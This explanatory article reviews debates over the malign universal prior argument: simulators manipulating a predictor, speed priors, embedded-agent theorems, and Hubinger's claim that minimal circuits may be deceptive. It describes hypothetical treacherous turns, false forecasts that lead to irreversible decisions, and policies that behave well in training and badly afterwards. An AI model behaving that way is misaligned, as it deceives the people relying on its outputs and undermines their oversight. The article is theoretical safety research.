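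One commenter also criticized Matolcsi's remedy, pointing out that expected values need probabilities too, since one has to assign weights to possible worlds before adding up the consequences in them. The commenter thought there was no fact about which copy of oneself one is, and that a prior over worlds is partly a choice, much like an ethical commitment. Matolcsi thought there might be an objective measure of how real each world is. Even so, he said, copies that take little compute to run can be used to manipulate raw probabilities but not expected values, because nobody cares much about what happens in a tiny simulation.

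Cole Wyeth commented at the time that the reasoning was too informal to accept, since intuition is a poor guide to description lengths. He nevertheless thought that Matolcsi had generalised the idea correctly, and that the original argument was no stronger, because nobody had reduced it to rigorous mathematics either. Matolcsi replied that the ordinary simulation argument was fairly strong, but he had low confidence that most simulations of an oracle would exist in order to influence other oracles.

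### Which steps each version needs

| Step in Christiano's argument | Kosoy | Matolcsi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The camera's data are costly to specify | Keeps it, as the cost of bridge rules | Drops it |
| 2. A simple universe with consequentialists costs few bits | Keeps it, though the AI only estimates what such universes contain | Drops it; the universe can be like ours |
| 3. Some inhabitants want to influence the prior | Keeps the motive; the target is any cartesian AI | Keeps the motive; the target is an oracle's advice |
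| 4. They take control of the simplest channels | Keeps it | Replaces it with large numbers of simulations |
| 5. They imitate data used for important decisions | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 6. No rival that fits the data is as short | Keeps only the comparison with the true hypothesis | Replaces it with a claim about what most simulations are for |
| 7. The treacherous turn | Keeps it | Keeps it, as false forecasts that lead to irreversible decisions |

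Kosoy's version is close to Christiano's and still depends on how many bits a short channel saves, but it doesn't require anyone to run the simulators' universe or compute the prior. Matolcsi's version also drops the dependence on bits, but it relies on the ratio of simulated to real oracles, which nobody can observe.

Both versions keep step 3 without adding to the support it had in 2016. They also leave step 6 weaker than Christiano did. Kosoy's review omits any rival hypothesis that explains the Holy One's special position without simulators, such as a rule that picks out the minds on which most depends. In Matolcsi's version, the equivalent rival is a simulation run for another purpose, such as research into how young civilisations behave. If 999 in every 1,000 simulations reproduced the likely course of events, the oracle in the example would again report about 90 percent for war and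 20 percent for surrender.

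## Whether the argument applies to predictors that can be computed

Kosoy and Matolcsi both consider reasoners that someone could in principle build, whereas Christiano's original argument concerns a prior that nobody can compute, including the inductor meant to use it and the simulators meant to influence it.

### What the simulators would be simulating

In August 2024, nostalgebraist asked in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* which universes the simulators could be searching in step 5, since people in any universe they can simulate use at best a computable substitute for the prior.

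The simulators certainly affect the universal prior, because it includes the program that computes them. But they cannot find out which effects they would want to have on it. They can study people who use a computable substitute, but nobody had shown that the simulators affect the substitute, and nostalgebraist gave two reasons to think they would not.

One reason is delay. Suppose the substitute runs many programs, including the one that computes the simulators' own universe. To watch a user, the simulators have to simulate the user's universe, the user's predictor and, inside that predictor, a copy of themselves. The copy runs more slowly than the simulators because the simulation also has to compute the user's galaxies and all the predictor's other programs. If each step of the copy takes a million of their steps, the copy has lived through only 1,000 years when they have lived through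 a billion. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the predictor reads a message, the simulators passed that moment in their own history long ago and can no longer change what they sent.

The simulators might avoid the delay by reasoning ahead of the slow simulation. nostalgebraist thought this could work for finding the output channel, since the predictor will probably reuse a channel it has used once. Choosing the message would be much harder, because the simulators would have to forecast the user's world over an extremely long time.

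The other reason is that people who need an answer by a deadline want a predictor that favours fast programs. A program that runs a universe until life evolves before it prints anything is extremely slow. A practical predictor would therefore give it very little weight, and the simulators would have little influence on the predictions people use.

Both reasons depend on what nostalgebraist called a gap, meaning that understanding a predictor "well enough for control purposes" has to take less computing power than running it. Otherwise the predictor's user could discard all the other programs and consult the simulators.

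### Whether the gap exists

One commenter replied that such gaps are very common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary widely in efficiency. The commenter gave the example of a government that recruits ten experts to advise it. One expert can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and exploit them, without setting up a copy of the government and hiring copies of all ten experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same, so the expert has to reason about them too. The first answered that this is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once and the best player wins.

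According to the reply, the malign program has to predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains it. The commenter accepted that a predictor that already made the best possible use of its computing power would not have this problem, but added that the algorithms people build rarely do. This changes the comparison in step 6, which depends on program length for the universal prior but, for a computable predictor, also depends on whether an agent inside can find a better method than the one the predictor's designers chose.

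The commenter also defended reasoning about an ideal predictor as a first approximation, just as computer scientists analyse an algorithm's worst case to learn how long it will usually take. nostalgebraist replied with a distinction from applied mathematics between the common case, where a small correction to a simple model makes only a small difference, and singular perturbation problems, where any correction, however small, changes the behaviour qualitatively. For example, the layer of air next to an aeroplane wing takes up a tiny part of the space around it, but a model that leaves the layer out gives wrong answers about the forces on the wing.

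nostalgebraist suspected that the malign prior was a problem of this kind. If simulators could compute the prior exactly, the prior inside their universe would be the same as the one outside, and a single consistent solution would describe both. If they can only approximate it, their approximation contains simulators who use a coarser approximation, which contains simulators with a coarser one still. The errors might settle down over many levels or grow until the result bears no resemblance to the original, and nostalgebraist did not claim to know which.

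The commenter agreed that the argument depended on this point and would not really work if the problem were definitely singular. The commenter thought it probably was not singular, but was not extremely confident, and gave the example of a chess program that has to consider its opponent considering the program's moves, and so on. The program can play well even if it treats the moves at the deeper levels as random.

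They also discussed reflective oracles, which Christiano had mentioned to Cohen. These give programs consistent answers about each other by allowing the answers to be random. A third participant thought the randomness would ruin any message. If a civilisation used an oracle to see its own future and then did the opposite, the only consistent answer would be a coin toss, just as the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. The commenter replied that a situation with 2^100 possible actions might have only two consistent outcomes, in which case the oracle conveys 99 bits. The third participant then suggested that an oracle is informative only about people who ignore it, but gave this up when reminded that equilibria in ordinary games narrow down what players do even though each player responds to the others. That participant ended the exchange by asking for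 "a proper mathematical model", which they expected to be difficult to set up.

In another branch of the thread, nostalgebraist broadly agreed with someone who instead described the victim as an agent that uses a built-in procedure to guess which universe it is in, and acts on the guess without considering that somebody may have manipulated it. The agent can use an approximation, so it needs no uncomputable powers. nostalgebraist still doubted that anyone would have a motive to manipulate it. If manipulators and victims are all beings in programs who are trying to locate themselves, everyone does better if nobody manipulates, and beings who reason alike could all refrain. Both accepted that the argument then needs some class of naive victims. The other participant thought that whole worlds of them might exist, but could not say that they do.

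### Wyeth's partial change of mind

In April 2025 Cole Wyeth considered the problem from the inductor's side. He had rejected Christiano's argument because he thought reasoning with the universal prior was correct. On that view, if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, people should also think it likely, and there has been no attack.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth describes a problem he had underestimated. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it and has to run on some physical machine, but Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which this is so. The anthropic update takes advantage of this missing bias. Solomonoff induction gives simulators who imitate only decision-makers credit for explaining why the bits come from a predictor's sensors and not from the inside of a star, which should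 not have been surprising in the first place. Wyeth thinks this apparent mistake makes the malign prior argument somewhat more credible.

He calls the universe where someone uses the prior Predictoria, and the one whose inhabitants want to influence it Adversaria. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory. Suppose the two universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Write K(*a*) for the number of bits needed to specify *a*, and K(*a* | *b*) for the number needed once *b* is given. The real planet and one simulation of it then take

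K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start | laws) + K(location of the planet)

K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start | laws) + K(location of the simulation)

Dai thought the two lengths would be roughly equal, so the side with more copies would get more weight, as in Matolcsi's version. A trillion simulations would put Adversaria about 40 bits ahead. This assumes that civilisations like Predictoria's are fairly likely to run such simulations later. Dai added that the simulators can end a simulation some time after interfering with it and start a new one from a history without interference. The real planet's inhabitants would then keep seeing nothing unusual, and the simulations' total weight would never fall.

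Wyeth disputes the last point. He argues that a full description of a simulation must also specify when the simulators interfere. They will prefer pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and few moments have them. Among a trillion moments, for example, at most about two million can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. Pivotal moments therefore become rarer over time, and Predictoria eventually learns that it is not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth says this does not settle the matter, because description lengths grow very slowly and the fear of interference could affect important decisions for many years. In the comments, he also denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one, presumably because picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits.

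What remains is a comparison of Adversaria's laws with the part of Predictoria's address that the simulators save by caring only about decision-makers. Wyeth cannot tell which takes more bits. He now thinks the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but lists what else it requires. Adversaria has to meet these conditions:

- Its description has to be short.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program had to spell out what intelligence is, it would be shorter to point directly at the predictor in Predictoria.
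- This probably has to happen early, because very late times may take many bits to specify. Wyeth credits Abram Demski, another researcher, with noticing this. He thinks the simple ways round it require a description of intelligence, which the previous condition rules out.
- The inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
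- They need a lot of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with rival universes of the same kind, though none of them can compute the universal prior, so they may struggle to reason about one another.

Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's people also have to be able to reason about Adversaria, presumably only approximately. This condition mirrors nostalgebraist's problem, since each side has to understand the other without being able to run it.

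Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth thinks Adversaria would not start with much more weight than its alternatives and would lose weight over time. He compares the argument to one for the existence of God, in which someone surprised to be a thinking being and not a rock concludes that a thinking creator takes a personal interest in them. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

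One commenter thought the fault might lie in the inductor's decision theory. An agent that refused to give in to simulators would give them no reason to simulate it, so it could consider the simulation unlikely. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before any decision theory can help, and those beliefs come from the prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis is just a belief, such as a sudden conviction that almost every available action will end in disaster. The first commenter tried to write the idea as a formula in which the probability of a simulation depends on whether the agent's choice takes the simulators into account. The other could not tell what that condition meant, and the discussion ended there.

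### Theorems about agents inside their worlds

Wyeth had also been studying how universal induction works when the predictor is part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from AIXI, the idealised agent that acts on a universal prior's predictions. AIXI treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world, like those of a person playing a video game. The paper defines a variant, joint AIXI, that applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and observations, so the same laws have to explain both.

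They then consider a simple world that returns each of the agent's actions, a 0 or a 1, as its next observation. A person would soon see the pattern, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to all the correct observations together falls to zero. The proof adapts an earlier theorem that the universal prior can fail to predict every second bit of a sequence even when each of those bits copies the one before.

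They also prove that if one rescales the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol to add up to one, the model eventually learns any deterministic world the theory covers, whatever actions the agent takes. Without rescaling, the probabilities add up to less than one, because some programs never print another symbol. It is an open problem whether something similar holds for worlds that involve chance.

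In the negative result, an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI may never choose those actions itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in an ordinary world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises another difficulty. Joint AIXI probably cannot be approximated from below, as the universal prior can, so a history that includes its actions may fall outside the class of hypotheses it considers. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI with reflective oracles. This version can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, and a program can approximate it ever more closely over time, but it still uses unlimited computing power.

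These theorems support Wyeth's general point that universal induction can go wrong when the predictor's own behaviour is part of the data. They do not involve simulators, prove any of Christiano's seven steps, or bound the number of bits lost at any step.

### Limits on length and running time

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested using a predictor that is computable from the start. It gives equal weight to every program of some fixed length N and runs each for at most T steps. Its total loss is at most about K bits more than that of any K-bit program that predicts well within those limits. This is the same kind of bound as for the universal prior, except that it covers only fast programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that computable approximations do not in general keep the convergence that defenders of the universal prior rely on when they dismiss the choice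 of machine as unimportant.

A critic replied that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because computing it takes so long. Any practical limit would exclude the simulators' universe too. To succeed, the predictor would have to find some fast program that happens to work, and that program might itself be a better method of induction, possibly with goals of its own. The proposer thought this very unlikely, because the shortest way to write a specific program is almost never a general method of induction that finds and runs it. The critic's intuition was that describing a moderately complex world can easily take more bits than describing many methods of induction, but neither estimated the lengths.

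The proposer relied on the error bound. The critic answered that this bound, like the one for the universal prior, does not limit when the errors occur, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post showing that the bound rules out inner predictors with goals. The proposer stood by the bound but conceded that a program on a real computer can do more than print predictions and might also attack the hardware.

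A speed prior, which Xu hoped might help because the universal prior ignores running time, replaces the sharp time limit with a gradual penalty. In one common form, a program of L bits that runs for *t* steps gets the weight

2^(−L) / *t*

so that each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit. The invented figures below extend the earlier example of a 300-bit intended program and a 200-bit simulator program.

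| Program | Length (bits) | Steps | Penalty for steps (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended program, runs our whole universe | 300 | 10^120 | 399 | 699 |
| Simulator program | 200 | 10^130 | 432 | 632 |
| Rough local model of the data source | 450 | 10^20 | 66 | 516 |

Under the universal prior, the simulators are 100 bits ahead of the intended program, which runs our universe, and 250 bits ahead of the local model. Under the speed prior, they are still 67 bits ahead of the intended program, but 116 bits behind the local model if that model predicts about as well as they do. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so it differs little between two enormous computations, and the speed prior helps only if a fast and reasonably accurate model exists. Even then, as the participants had suspected in 2017, the danger might come from a program that is also fast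 because it reasons about what simulators would want without running their universe.

### Whether the fastest solution could be deceptive

Christiano had raised the general question in *Open question*, a 2018 post about "daemons", meaning agents with their own goals that arise inside a system optimised for another purpose. He asked whether they could arise in a minimal circuit, the smallest network of logic gates that solves a given problem. One might try to prove that they could not by showing that removing a daemon from a circuit always leaves a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. Christiano points out that no efficient procedure can remove an obfuscated daemon, so most of the obvious proofs fail.

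Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a pessimistic answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He first explained why strong pressure for speed might favour honest programs. A deceptive program behaves well in training and badly afterwards, so it has to spend time checking whether training is over, which an honest program doesn't need to do.

His objection concerns programs that learn. Suppose a system has to handle many tasks of the form "classify this image according to these training examples". The fastest way to do them all may be to train a model on each set of examples and then run it. The whole circuit is as small as possible, but nothing makes it search for models that are equally small, and if it searches for simple models instead, it may find a deceptive one.

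Suppose the smallest circuit that reaches some average score on a set of tasks works by searching for a policy and then running it, and that the search finds a deceptive policy for one of the tasks. The tasks can be combined into a single larger task, with rewards set so that a circuit reaches the required score on the larger task exactly when it does so on the set. The same circuit is then the smallest one for the larger task, and it behaves deceptively whenever the task with the deceptive policy comes up.

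A commenter noticed that this proof uses no property of deception and does not need the circuit to search, so all the difficulty is in the premises. Another doubted the main premise. People train models because they cannot write down the right policies themselves, but the smallest circuit could have those policies built in, even if nobody could find it. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every new task, while a learning algorithm needs a constant amount of time per task. He thought nobody would beat something like gradient descent, which moves downhill step by step, at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The second commenter agreed that a table would fail for an unlimited number of inputs but still expected good built-in heuristics to beat a search.

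If Hubinger is right, a speed prior could exclude simulated universes and still be unsafe. The deceptive model in his argument isn't in another universe and doesn't control an output channel, so steps 2 and 4 play no part. It only needs to be simple enough for a fast search to find, and to gain something from being selected. Hubinger left open whether a time penalty could be part of a solution. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of his later views, gives a different reason for doubt. Deceptive models are slower than honest ones, but a preference for low computation strong enough to rule them out would make the resulting systems uncompetitive.

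### Neural networks

In 2020 Christiano conjectured that neural networks have a version of the same problem. Before a network sees any data, its design and training method make some solutions easier to reach than others, which works as a prior. He thought an intelligent agent could arrive at a better prior by thinking, for instance by making the anthropic update. If such an agent is easy enough to specify, training may produce a network that uses the agent to make its predictions, and the agent could later make a treacherous turn.

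He offered this as an informal argument and said it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. The argument requires that something inside the predictor predicts better than the predictor's own method, a condition that also came up in the later reply to nostalgebraist. His preferred remedy was therefore to give the system a prior so good that no agent inside it could do better. One reader asked how anyone could learn a prior known to be safe by starting from one that may be malign, since the malign prior might favour a replacement with a hidden treacherous turn.

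Christiano later played down the practical importance of the malign prior in his exchange with Wentworth. But *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* treats a malign prior as a major issue in designing an AI system's goals, whether the system's hypotheses come from the universal prior, a time-penalised version of it or a neural network.

The participant who had described the naive victim to nostalgebraist thought the argument was irrelevant to real AI systems. A system that grew out of a trained language model would probably not have a separate procedure for guessing its universe and obeying the result, and could discard hypotheses that contain manipulators, as people can. The commenter who had defended the gap disagreed, arguing that the malign prior is an extreme case of a common fault. A game-playing program may learn to overvalue some intermediate goal, such as money, and then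 consider only plans that bring in a lot of it. It will then seem to want money for its own sake, even if its designers gave it exactly the right goal and that goal does not include money.
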